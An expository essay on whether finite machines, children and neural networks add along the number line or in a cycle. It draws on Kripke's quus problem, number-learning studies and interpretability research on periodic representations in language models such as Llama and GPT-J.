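The skeptic can still say that the adder is a broken machine with 101 states, so Kripke's point about malfunction still stands. The argument from finite size is much weaker, because engineers can test all 200 entries of a decimal adder, and even a sum with a trillion columns uses only those entries.

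### Why finite automata can't multiply

No finite automaton can multiply numbers of every length in this way. In 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000, the machine reads three pairs of zeros from the right, then a pair of 1s in the fourth column. After that it reads only zeros, but it must write a 1 in the seventh column, three columns later. When the numbers have n zeros instead of three, the delay is n columns, and a machine with a fixed number of states can't keep track of delays of every length.

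During the wait, every input is the same, so each state of the machine depends only on the one before. A machine with k states must return to an earlier state within k steps. If it has written only zeros so far, it will repeat the same steps and write zeros forever. It therefore gets the product wrong when n is larger than k, so a machine with a million states would fail on numbers with a million and one zeros.

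A finite device can add numbers of any length because it only has to remember a carry of 0 or 1 from the earlier columns. It can also multiply by a fixed number. Multiplying by 7, for example, needs carries from 0 to 6. But multiplying two numbers that can both be of any length may require the device to remember more than its states can hold.

Muller (1994), in *Some Characterizations of Functions Computable in On-Line Arithmetic*, proved a related result for machines that receive the leading digit first. If such a machine has finitely many states, it can compute only functions made of pieces of the form ax + by + c, where a, b and c are rational constants. Addition has this form, but the machine can't multiply x by y.

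People get around the limit by writing partial products on paper and returning to them later. The limit doesn't apply to the network that multiplies modulo 113, because there are only 112 × 112 = 12,544 pairs of numbers from 1 to 112 to multiply.

### The same circuit in two systems

A clock with ten positions can do all of addition modulo 10, or one step of addition on natural numbers of any size. If its output is the final answer, then 8 + 7 = 5, which is correct modulo 10. In a column adder, the same turn gives the last digit of 15, and the adder keeps the carry and uses it in the next column. The clock works the same way in both systems, so an engineer who examined only the clock couldn't tell which system it came from.

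Fu and colleagues found that this difference can affect which representations a network learns. They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on addition problems alone. In one experiment, the numbers had up to nine digits and the model read three digits per token. A sum such as 478,912 + 367,455 then has two columns:

- 912 + 455 = 1,367, which gives the token 367 and a carry of 1.
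- 478 + 367 + 1 = 846, which gives the token 846 and no carry.

The answer is 846,367. Each output token is a sum modulo 1,000 plus any carry, so the task is column addition in base 1,000 instead of base 10. Unlike the serial adder, the transformer writes the leading token first, so it must compute the carry from the lower tokens before it writes them.

In the other experiment, the two numbers and their sum were all at most 999, so each fitted in a single token. None of the 500,500 such problems wraps around. Fu and colleagues point out that the training data would be identical if the sums were modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111.

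They ran each experiment with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, which are methods for adjusting a network's weights during training, and two random starting points for each. With multi-token addition, both optimizers led to the same periodic structure. A probe that placed each number on a circle identified its last digit 84% of the time, compared with 11% for a model trained on single-token addition, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

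The single-token results varied with the optimizer and the starting point. Muon produced periodic patterns, but their periods didn't correspond to residues such as the last digit. With AdamW, the model learned to solve new problems from only one of the two starting points.

The multi-token numbers were also longer, which could have explained the difference. Fu and colleagues tested this by training models on six-digit addition with two ways of splitting the numbers into tokens. The expected periodic structure appeared when each token held three digits but not when most numbers were single tokens. So how the numbers are split matters even when the sums are the same size.

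Modular steps don't always produce this structure. It appeared when the researchers wrote the numbers in base 15 but not in base 16. They suggest that base 15 helps because the task splits into smaller ones modulo 3 and modulo 5, while 16 has no such split. Circles don't generally require a split, because the small network learned them modulo 113, which is prime.

The multi-token models developed circles when trained on ordinary addition, because each token of the answer wraps around at 1,000. A circle inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the whole network does modular arithmetic.

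### Do trained networks keep going?

A network that had learned the column method could add numbers longer than any in its training, and some small networks do this fairly well. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) describes a recurrent network, which reads its input in steps and keeps an internal state between them, much like a serial adder. After training on three-digit numbers, the network added six-digit numbers almost perfectly and ten-digit numbers with high accuracy.

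*NCPU* (2026) reports a similar result for a grid of cells that all follow one learned rule. Models trained on two-digit binary numbers did worse as the test numbers grew longer, but length made little difference to models trained on three or more digits. Two-digit numbers have no middle position for a carry to pass through, so models trained on them have no chance to learn that step.

These grids also show that a device can have the right rule and still break down. Training required the right answer from step 64 to step 128. When the researchers ran four models past step 128, three had lost most of their answers by step 256.

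Transformers often add longer numbers less accurately. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) applied the quus problem to language models. They found that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers up to the longest length in their training, but failed abruptly beyond it. They also gave language models from 2024 and 2025 an explicit rule for adding one column at a time with a carry. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 90% to 39%, and that of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0%.

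Barman and colleagues conclude that the models haven't mastered applying a rule repeatedly. For Qwen, occasional slips could explain much of the drop in accuracy. It got 90% of five-digit sums right, as we would expect if it got each column right 97.9% of the time. At that rate it would get 48% of 35-digit sums right, not far above the actual 39%. By the same calculation, Llama would get 25% right, but it got none, so slips at a constant rate can't explain its failure.

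The researchers had also asked the models to write out every step. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums also had every step correct. In the other 66, the model reached the right total without correctly following the rule it had been given, so its correct answers are poor evidence that it was adding column by column.

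## What would show that a system adds in a cycle rather than along the number line?

Psychologists asked a similar question about children long before researchers found circles in networks that add. A child who can count to nine may be learning the natural numbers or a cycle that eventually starts over. The child would count nine cookies the same way in either case, so the difference would appear only when counting past nine.

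### Fran and Jan

In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the number words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Each twin notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and infers that the next word always means one more. Many psychologists believe that children come to understand the natural numbers through this inference.

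A few months later, Fran has learned the usual English number words, while a "diabolic parent" has taught Jan to start again after "nine":

| Cookies on the plate | Fran | Jan |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | "nine" | "nine" |
| 10 | "ten" | "none" |
| 11 | "eleven" | "one" |
| 21 | "twenty-one" | "one" |

Jan gives the remainder after dividing the number of cookies by 10. She still follows the inference, because whenever someone adds a cookie she moves to the next word on her list, just as Fran does. But she has only ten number words, and "none" comes after "nine", so her system doesn't have the structure of the natural numbers. Rips and colleagues conclude that the inference can't be what gives a child the natural numbers. Fran also had to learn how the list of words continues.

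Jan's "one" covers 1, 11, 21 and so on, so Jan and Fran don't just have different names for the same numbers. Their words don't pair off one to one, the way French "onze" pairs with English "eleven". Jan's system isn't especially strange, either. Children everywhere learn cycles for hours, weekdays and months, though Rips and colleagues know of no culture that counts objects in general this way.

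### Is this the usual doubt about induction?

Any finite run of examples fits many rules, as Kripke's quus shows. Rips and colleagues think the twins face a different problem. A skeptic about "plus" compares two well-defined functions that both fit the evidence. The twins have no such alternatives to compare, because neither has learned what comes after "nine" when they make the inference. For them, "the next word" is vague beyond "nine" rather than ambiguous between "ten" and "none". The quus problem, by contrast, applies equally to Fran and Jan.

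In a 2008 paper, Rips and colleagues make the same point with a child called Wolfgang, who is learning the notes of the C major scale. He has memorized the letters C, D, E and F in order and learned that the first three name neighboring white keys on the piano. He infers that each new letter names the next white key to the right. He is right, but he has no way of knowing that the letters return to C after B instead of continuing to H, I and J. Wolfgang and Fran reason in the same way, although only his sequence forms a cycle.

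Pantsar (2021), in *Bootstrapping of integer concepts*, agrees with the philosopher Jacob Beck that the problem affects all learning from examples. A child who has correctly grasped 8,526,902 could still get 8,526,903 wrong. In Pantsar's view, a child could avoid the problem only by being born with every number concept, which a finite brain can't hold, or with a rule for generating them. He finds no evidence that such a rule is inborn, partly because some cultures don't have one.

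The two sides may be describing different stages of learning. Before a child has heard any word after "nine", there is nothing to be right or wrong about. Once the child has heard hundreds of number words, whether the list ever starts again is an ordinary question about induction. A trained network is past both stages because its weights no longer change, so researchers can directly test how it continues the sequence.

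### What the first few numbers mean

In *How to learn the natural numbers*, Margolis and Laurence (2008) argue that the story of the twins depends on a loose description of what the twins know at the start. Rips and colleagues describe "two" as referring to "a property of" collections that contain two objects. Such collections share many properties, including that of having either two or twelve members. If "two" has so loose a meaning, it can easily become Jan's "two". Margolis and Laurence suppose instead that "two" means exactly two from the start. Jan would then have to give up something she already knew before she could call twelve cookies "two".

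They suggest that these exact meanings come from a small inborn network. The network receives one signal for each object the child is tracking, and each signal adds 1 to the input of a "one" unit and 0.5 to the input of a "two" unit. A unit turns on when its input reaches 1. A single object turns on only the "one" unit. Two objects turn on the "two" unit, which then sends −2 to the "one" unit and switches it off. Units for three and four work similarly. On this account, the units represent one, two, three and four because they respond reliably to collections of those sizes.

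The network that adds modulo 113 has no such connection to collections. Its input for 2 is a label the researchers chose, and no pair of objects ever affects it. So Margolis and Laurence's reply about children can't show that this network's 2 is the natural number. Llama is harder to classify, because it never encounters two cookies but learned from text whose writers used "two" for pairs of things.

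Margolis and Laurence also deny that children need to know the axioms of arithmetic. Someone can think about water without knowing that it is H₂O, and a child's number concepts can obey the axioms even if the child doesn't know that they do. Likewise, we don't need to find the statement "every number has a successor" among a network's states before crediting the network with natural numbers.

Rips and colleagues reply that children often revise the meanings they give words. A child may first use "shoe" only for shoes that nobody is wearing, and later extend it to all shoes. Jan could extend "one" to eleven cookies in the same way. If early meanings could never change, Wolfgang couldn't learn that "C" names several keys on the piano.

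Their other reply, the system in which "nineteen" leads back to "ten", doesn't require Jan to revise anything. She would count up to nineteen cookies normally but call twenty cookies "ten", so she would pass a test at ten and fail one at twenty. Passing at one boundary therefore doesn't show that a learner has the natural numbers, because the cycle may close later.

### A model that can learn either system

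Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a computer model of a child learning number words. The model searches for a short program that takes a set of objects and returns a word. Its program for ordinary counting has two steps:

1. If the set has one object, return "one".
2. Otherwise, take an object away, find the word for what remains, and return the next word on the list.

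Given three ducks, the program removes one duck and then another, leaving one. It calls that set "one", the set of two "two" and the full set "three". A program that counts in a cycle of five needs an extra condition that returns "one" if the word for the remaining set is "five".

The model is biased toward short programs that fit the examples. Given examples of ordinary counting, it learned "one", "two" and "three" in turn and then jumped to the program for the whole list, much as children do. When the examples were instead labeled in a cycle of five, so that six objects were "one", it learned the cyclic program. The model can therefore learn the natural numbers without having them built in.

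A cyclic program, such as one for Jan's system, gives the wrong words for sets larger than its cycle, so ordinary examples count against it. It is also longer than a program that doesn't cycle, and the model counts that length against it even if the cycle is so large that no example reaches the end.

Which program is shorter depends on the available operations. Piantadosi and colleagues left an operation for taking remainders out of their model because they saw no independent reason to think that young children have one. They acknowledge that including it would change the model's predictions considerably. On a circle, modular addition is simpler than ordinary addition, so a preference for simplicity favors the number line in their model but the cycle in a clock circuit.

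The model also takes the list of number words as given. If the word after "fifty" were "one", the program for ordinary counting would produce a cycle too. Piantadosi and colleagues leave open how children learn that the next word is always new. They suggest that a child who had found the next word to be new 50 times would be surprised by a repeat on the 51st.

The psychologist Susan Carey calls it "bootstrapping" when children first learn a list of meaningless words and then use it to build new concepts. In *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013) question whether the model does this. Their objection concerns how well the model supports Carey's theory and doesn't affect the finding that one learner can acquire either system.

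### Counting only part of the way

A child who can count only to ten hasn't learned a cycle, but may not have learned the natural numbers either. In *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008) distinguish simple counting, reciting number words up to some fixed point, from advanced counting, the ability to give the next numeral after any numeral. They think only advanced counting shows knowledge of the whole system. They also require every member of a sequence to have exactly one immediate successor before they call it the natural numbers, which excludes a list that stops at ten.

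Carey, in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, replies that simple counting already represents a finite subset of the natural numbers. In her view, a number word gets its content from its relations to the other words on the list and from the child's ability to represent the sizes of actual sets. A child who can count seven cookies but not seventy could then represent the natural number seven.

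This dispute is about whether a system must have the whole structure of the natural numbers to represent part of it. If so, a system with a limited range can represent natural numbers only if it can also generate further ones. Carey's view gives more support to the claim that the helix represents natural numbers, because it allows a system to represent them over a limited range. It doesn't support the same claim about the small network, where 112 is followed by 0, which is correct for residues modulo 113 but wrong for natural numbers.

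### Testing the boundary

The example of the twins suggests a test for whether a system counts in a cycle. We can add one to the last number before the cycle would close and see whether the system treats the result as the number at the start. For Jan, the test is whether she distinguishes ten from zero.

Jan's answers are evidence of a cycle because they start over and continue in order, with "one" for eleven cookies and "two" for twelve. A wrong answer at the boundary isn't enough to show a cycle. A child who says "lots" for ten cookies has run out of words, and one who says "nine" for every larger plate is stuck at nine.

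Words alone can also be misleading. Margolis and Laurence describe a second version of Jan, whose concepts repeat even though her number words never do. She says "eleven" for eleven cookies but would also accept "one", because the two words mean the same to her. Listening to her count would not reveal this, but asking her whether the plate has one cookie on it would. Conversely, a system's answers may repeat while its internal states keep the totals distinct, so the test has to examine internal states as well as answers.

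Researchers can't test whether the small network treats an input of 113 as 0, because it has inputs only for the numbers 0 to 112. Jan, by contrast, can see that a plate of ten cookies looks different from an empty one, even if she calls both "none". For the network, 113 arises only as the sum of two smaller numbers, such as 56 and 57, and the network was trained to answer 0 for those pairs.

Researchers could still check whether the network's internal states differ for totals such as 17 and 130, as they would have to if it computed the ordinary total first.

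Llama is easier to test, because it handles months, which repeat, as well as numbers, which don't.

### Two ways to find February

Llama could answer "what month is six months after August?" in two ways. One is to rotate around its ring of months. If each month takes up 30° and January is at 30°, August is at 240°. Adding six months, or 180°, gives 420°, which is the same position as 60°, February. The other way is to add 8 and 6 to get 14, a number the first method never produces, and then work out that the fourteenth month is February.

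To find out which method Llama uses, Feucht and colleagues asked it about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. For months, this made 288 questions, from "one month after January" to "twenty-four months after December". They sorted the questions by the ordinary total, counting January as 1 and, for weekdays, Monday as 1:

| Ordinary total | Months correct | Weekdays correct | Hours correct |
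|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| In the third cycle | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

On a ring, the step from December to January is like any other, so four months after November should be no harder to work out than four months after January. Larger totals tend to involve longer offsets, which might explain part of the decline, but the gap remains when the offset is at most twelve months. Within that limit, Llama correctly answered all 66 questions that stayed within the year but only about two-thirds of the 78 that ran into the next year.

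These scores are evidence against simple turning, but they don't show what Llama does instead. It may have seen fewer examples that cross the end of a year, and so learned that part of the ring less well.

### Where the addition happens

Feucht and colleagues next looked for where Llama combines the month with the offset. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a few directions in a network's state that carry a particular piece of information. Researchers can then patch only those directions. For example, they can take the month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April". If they have found the right directions, Llama should answer December, which is two months after October.

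In the months task, changing eight of the 4,096 directions was enough. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, the researchers could swap the month or the offset separately, and Llama gave the predicted answer at least 93% of the time. Just after that part, they could no longer change the month cleanly, but they could swap the answer. Results for weekdays and hours were similar, which suggests that Llama combines the two inputs at this layer in all three tasks.

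Probes found the ring of months elsewhere, at the token for the month in the question, throughout the layers. At the last token, where Llama forms its answer, they couldn't reliably find a ring until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. The probes searched only the five directions with the most variation, so they could have missed a fainter ring. Still, the result suggests that Llama doesn't add by turning the ring it uses for months.

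### Patching in both directions

The strongest evidence comes from moving states between month questions and plain sums. Feucht and colleagues took the state that Llama forms for "6+8=" and inserted it into questions about months. If later layers convert totals into months, the model should answer "February" rather than "14", whatever the original question was. Inserting the state at layer 18 produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each of the three cyclic tasks. For months, it worked about as often as Llama answers ordinary month questions correctly.

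This shows that the later layers can turn a state for 14 into February, but not that month questions normally produce such a state. The layers could process it even if they don't usually receive it.

Patching in the other direction, from month questions into plain sums, provides the missing evidence. It produced the ordinary total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never made a month more likely as the answer. So the month questions had produced something the model could use as a number in a plain sum.

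The way the researchers built the patch also makes this more convincing. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough translation can find almost any algorithm in a network, but this patch used at most 24 directions. The researchers found those directions by training on months and plain sums separately. Neither search included training on moving a total from one task to the other, so they hadn't trained the patch to do this.

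The boundary test compares "three months after June" with "twelve months after September." Both lead to September, but the ordinary totals are 9 and 21. A state that held only the month would be the same for both. After patching, totals of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, as did other pairs of totals that correspond to the same month, so Llama isn't adding modulo 12 at layer 18.

This makes Llama the reverse of the second Jan, who uses different words for one and eleven cookies but has the same concept for both. Llama gives the same month for totals that it distinguishes internally.

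Comparing 9 and 21 doesn't exclude every cycle. A system that added modulo 10, as the original Jan does, would also distinguish them, because their last digits differ. A better test is 14 and 24, which share a last digit. In the patching results, each total led to its own number, which suggests that the state separates this pair too.

### Where the errors come from

On month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, 63% of interventions brought out a correct total, which suggests that the main source of error was converting the total into a month. Patching in larger totals from plain addition prompts supports this. Llama had trouble converting those totals too, and made much the same mistakes as it did on ordinary month questions.

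The other 37% are harder to interpret because Llama may have added incorrectly in some cases, and the patch may have failed to carry over a correct total in others.

The hours task also shows the order of the steps. Patches from the middle layers gave the ordinary total, while patches from later layers gave the converted hour. For ten hours after 18:00, the model would first have 28 and later 04:00.

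The weekday results are less clear. After patching, the outputs were in the right order but consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model has no standard way to number the days. They also found that the model relies mainly on periods of 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, and infer that it couldn't distinguish 6 from 16 or 26. If so, its weekday totals, like Jan's, have only the last digit fixed.

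Llama's accuracy on weekdays partly fits this idea. The model got 90% of questions right when the total was at most 14, but only 25% when the total was from 15 to 21, as it might if it confused 15 with 5. However, accuracy fell just as sharply for months and hours, and for months the patches show that the total was often correct. Totals of 6 and 16 also stand for different weekdays, so a model that knew only the last digit couldn't reliably get both right.

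### Asking for a remainder directly

Feucht and colleagues also gave Llama explicit questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" They sampled 1,000 questions with inputs from 1 to 200 and moduli from 2 to 100. Accuracy was low for most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24, the lengths of the three cycles. Llama did better on questions about weekdays, months and hours than on explicit questions with the same moduli and a similar range of totals.

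This makes it unlikely that Llama answers calendar questions using a general skill at modular arithmetic that it can also apply on request. But the result is weak evidence about what its internal states represent. Many people can work out what time it will be in five hours without knowing what "mod 12" means. Llama may fail an explicit question because the notation is unfamiliar or because it has trouble with the final division, even if some part of the model adds in a cycle.

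### The +100 echo

Patching states from month questions into plain sums had an unexpected side effect. A state from "six months after August" raised the probability of 14, as predicted, but also that of 114, and sometimes made 114 more likely than 14. Feucht and colleagues call this an echo, and found it for weekdays and hours as well.

The researchers suggest that Llama never needs the hundreds digit for these questions. The largest total in the months task is 36, and totals in the hours task stay well below 100. Since the circles fix a number only up to multiples of 100, some other feature has to distinguish 14 from 114, and that feature seems to be weak or missing in the states they moved.

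A state can leave out the hundreds without representing a remainder, so this may differ from Jan's failure to distinguish ten from zero, though it looks like the same failure with a cycle of 100. Paper forms used to have "19" printed before a blank for the year, and someone who wrote "84" in the blank meant 1984, although the two digits by themselves could also fit 1884 or 2084. The state for 14 may be incomplete in the same way, with the rest of the model supplying the hundreds.

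Plain addition gives this reading some support. Llama answers 60 + 70 with 130, and it got 97.2% of sums right in a set with totals up to 200. If its complete state for a sum determined only the last two digits, it would have to guess between 30 and 130, so it passes the boundary test at 100. The month questions never reach 100, so Llama's answers to them can't show whether it would treat 114 as 14.

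A further experiment could help explain the echo by checking whether 114 appears more often when the plain sum receiving the patch is above 100 than when it is below. If it does, the hundreds digit probably came from what the patch left in place. If 114 is equally common in both cases, the later layers are more likely filling in the missing digit without information about its value.

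## What does each periodic component do in the computation?

When Llama favors 114 over 14 on a month question, the last two digits are right and only the hundreds digit is wrong. Mistakes like this help show what each part of a representation contributes. If a network loses one component and then misses the last digit but still gets the rough size right, that component probably helped supply the last digit.

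### Removing long and short waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind on GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI language model from 2019. They first trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." Neither number was above 260, so every answer fitted in a single token. The model then got 99.7% of new questions right.

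Researchers followed an answer as it formed by taking the weights that turn the model's last state into scores for the possible answers and applying them to earlier states. Between layers 20 and 30, the resulting answers were mostly wrong but often within 10 of the right one, and later layers supplied the exact number.

They used the same method to score what each part of each layer adds to the state. For 15 + 93 = 108, the feed-forward part of layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. The attention part of layer 40 raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. Most feed-forward layers also raised the scores of numbers close to 108, whatever their remainders.

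Fourier analysis breaks such a list of scores into waves of different periods. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (A wave of period 2.5 repeats every five whole numbers, so it too depends only on the remainder after division by 5.) Zhou and colleagues drew the line between short and long waves at a period of 10.4, just above the period-10 wave. Then they filtered one kind or the other out of everything the attention or feed-forward layers contributed, and tested the model again:

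| Layers filtered | Correct without long waves | Correct without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The feed-forward layers supply the rough size of the answer, since removing their long waves makes accuracy collapse, while removing those of the attention layers barely changes it. Both kinds of layer supply short waves. Those from the attention layers matter more, but the feed-forward layers can partly make up for their loss, so accuracy falls to 27.1% only when both kinds of layer lose their short waves.

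Without long waves in the feed-forward layers, the model's wrong answers were always off by a multiple of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without short waves in the attention layers, every wrong answer was less than 6 away from the right one.

Each filter removes many waves at once, so these results don't separate period 2 from period 5 or 10. Zhou and colleagues also tested the model with a single wave kept and all the others removed. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answer had the correct parity on 99.6% of questions. With only the period-520 wave, the answers clustered around the right one but were wrong more than 96% of the time. The period-2 wave is therefore enough to determine the answer's parity, but the complete model may not depend on it for that, because a period-10 wave carries the same information.

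A comparison with a model that was not pretrained supports the same conclusion without any filtering. GPT-2-XL, trained on the same questions from random initial weights, never developed strong short waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and all its wrong answers were within 2 of the right one. It had learned to estimate sums very closely but had no mechanism for correcting the last digit.

The number embeddings from ordinary language training seem to help a model learn addition. GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) got only 54% of sums right when trained from a random start. When it was given the pre-trained model's embeddings and these were kept fixed, it got 100% right in all five runs. This shows that the embeddings contain something useful for addition, although they contain much besides waves.

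### What each circle rules out

The clock's scoring rule explains why the mistakes take these forms. On a circle of period T, a candidate that is d away from the right answer scores cos(2πd/T), while the right answer scores 1. Suppose that the helix's four circles count equally. A wrong answer then falls behind the right one by these amounts:

| Distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
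|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three small circles separate 108 from 106 and 107 by a wide margin, but they give every number ending in 8, including 98 and 118, the same score. Only the large circle separates 108 from 98 and 118, and by a small margin. Without the small circles, 107 and 109 would score almost as high as 108.

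The real weights are not equal, and a model can also use its line and other features. Even so, the table implies that an unfiltered model's most likely mistake on a sum should be an answer 10 too high or too low.

### Why GPT-J is so often off by ten

GPT-J's errors fit this prediction. It answers 19.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 incorrectly, and more than half of its wrong answers are numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of these wrong numbers were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high.

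People also get sums wrong by 10, usually because they forget to carry. Someone who adds 27 and 45 and forgets the carried 1 gets 62 instead of 72. If GPT-J were making the same mistake, its answers would be 10 too low mainly on problems whose last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a chi-squared test and found that such problems were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among GPT-J's other errors.

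The finding of "no significant difference" is unlikely to be due to too few cases, because the figures imply more than 400 answers that were 10 too low. If forgotten carries had caused them, nearly all would involve last digits that add up to 10 or more, compared with 45% of all possible pairs of digits, and a gap that large would have been hard to miss.

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined how GPT-J turns the helix for the sum into scores for possible answers. They studied the 693 neurons that account for about 80% of the neurons' direct effect on those scores. Each neuron typically raised and lowered the scores in a repeating pattern, often with the same period as its response to the sum. Across all the sums, the strongest wave in GPT-J's final scores most often had a period of 10, so answers 10 away from the right one also got high scores. The scores also generally favored smaller numbers,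 which would explain why GPT-J's wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

This explanation fits the errors well, but Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't test it by strengthening the slower components to see whether the errors of 10 disappeared.

Other models make similar errors. Zhou and colleagues gave several models the same kind of questions and found that the error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of GPT-J's mistakes, 73% of Phi-2's, 87% of PaLM 2's, and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. Forgotten carries would produce the same figures. Zhou and colleagues had no access to the internal states of PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and nobody ran the carrying test on those three models.

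A more recent model makes an error of the next larger size. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked language models how many identical items a long string contained. Beyond a certain length, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash began to miscount, and 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. When they asked only for the last digit of the count, the model answered correctly over the whole range they tested. But the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the missing hundred may come from an error in that reasoning rather than in a circular representation.

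### A question that needs only parity

Another way to isolate a component is to ask a question that needs nothing else. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J prompts of the form "a modulo 2", whose answer is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. It got 95.6% right. They then repeated their patching test with the same reconstructions as for addition:

| State inserted | Rise in the right answer's score |
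|---|---|
| Circles alone | 1.12 |
| Helix | 1.11 |
| PCA | 1.00 |
| Full saved state | 0.98 |
| Polynomial | 0.88 |

The helix did at least as well as the full state, so it seems to keep whatever GPT-J uses to answer this question. The last row of the table is evidence against crediting the period-2 component. The degree-nine polynomial produced 90% of the full state's effect, yet it can't have carried the parity of the numbers in any usable form. A polynomial of that degree can change direction at most eight times, while parity switches 99 times between 0 and 99.

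The measure may be the cause. It records how much the right answer's score rises, which can happen when the scores for 0 and 1 rise together. The effects are also small compared with the addition test, where the full state raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Comparing the scores for 0 and 1 would have been a better test of parity.

For addition, the period-2 circle seems to be the least important of the four. Kantamneni and Tegmark limited Pythia's helix to fewer circles and chose the set that worked best in patching. The best single circle had period 100, the best pair added period 10, and the best three added period 5. That order makes sense if the model first computes a rough answer and then refines it with the shorter-period circles.

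### Neurons that specialize in one period

The 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama allow a closer look at the periodic components because each neuron belongs to one period. A neuron adds a fixed direction to the network's state, scaled by its activity. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons whose directions lay largely within the part of the state that their patching experiments had shown to carry the total. They found 28 such neurons for plain sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. The smaller sets all fall inside the set of 28, except for one neuron for hours.

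The researchers had separately trained probes to look for circles of every period up to 150 in Llama's states for sums. The probes reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As the total goes up, a neuron's activity rises and falls with one of these six periods, and the direction the neuron adds lies in the plane of the circle with the same period. Neurons with different periods add directions at right angles to each other, so the neurons for one period can move their circle without moving the others.

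Feucht and colleagues plotted the work of four groups for the question of what time it will be four hours after 18:00. The circles should combine 18 and 4 like this:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Totals below 100 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on |
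| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82 |

In all four planes, the neurons' combined arrow pointed to the position of 22. Five totals below 100, including 22, fit all four circles. The period-50 circle would rule out the other four, because the only totals below 100 that fit it are 22 and 72, and 72 isn't among the five.

Removing all 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, which shows that they matter together but not what each group does. The best evidence for that comes from the two neurons with a period of 2. One is active when an even and an odd number give an odd total, and the other only when two even numbers give an even total. They push the state in opposite directions. Neither description covers two odd numbers, whose total is also even, so the pair doesn't signal every case explicitly.

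When Feucht and colleagues set only these two neurons to zero on month questions, the model's answers became what they describe as blurred, with some of the probability moving from the right answer to its neighbors of the wrong parity. If the total is 7, for example, the month for 7 would lose probability to the months for 6 and 8.

The scoring rule predicts this blurring. If the six circles counted equally, an answer one step away would score 2.94 lower than the right one, and 2 of that would come from the period-2 circle. Without that circle, the right answer would still score highest, but only by 0.94. The two neurons therefore add no information that the period-10 circle lacks, but they make the difference between neighboring answers' scores much larger.

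Feucht and colleagues report no similar test for the other groups, such as removing only the period-5 neurons. Their selection probably also missed some neurons with long periods. When they kept the 28 selected neurons and set the layer's other neurons to zero, most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers, where the rough size of the answer would matter most.

### Strong waves that no simple probe can read

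Much of the research on circles in language models begins with peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a Fourier analysis of the number embeddings. In 2026, Fu and colleagues, a team that included all four researchers from the GPT-2 study, showed that these peaks establish little by themselves. They also found peaks in plain counts of numbers in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

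The LSTM is a more serious warning, because it's a trained language model, and probes recovered no remainders from it despite its strong period-10 signal. Fu and colleagues proved that this can happen with a signal of any strength. Their proof gives each number a position on a line, and a version with only ten numbers shows how it works. Place each number n from 0 to 9 at

e(n) = (n mod 2) + B × (n/2, rounded down)

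The first term depends on parity, and the second depends on size, weighted by B. With B = 0.1, the even numbers lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the odd numbers at 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. A linear probe, which can cut the line at one point, separates all the even numbers from the odd ones with a cut at 0.7.

With B = 10, the ten numbers lie at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21, 30, 31, 40 and 41. Even and odd numbers now alternate, and no single cut gets more than six of them right. With 1,000 numbers, the best cut would get 50.1% of them right, barely better than chance.

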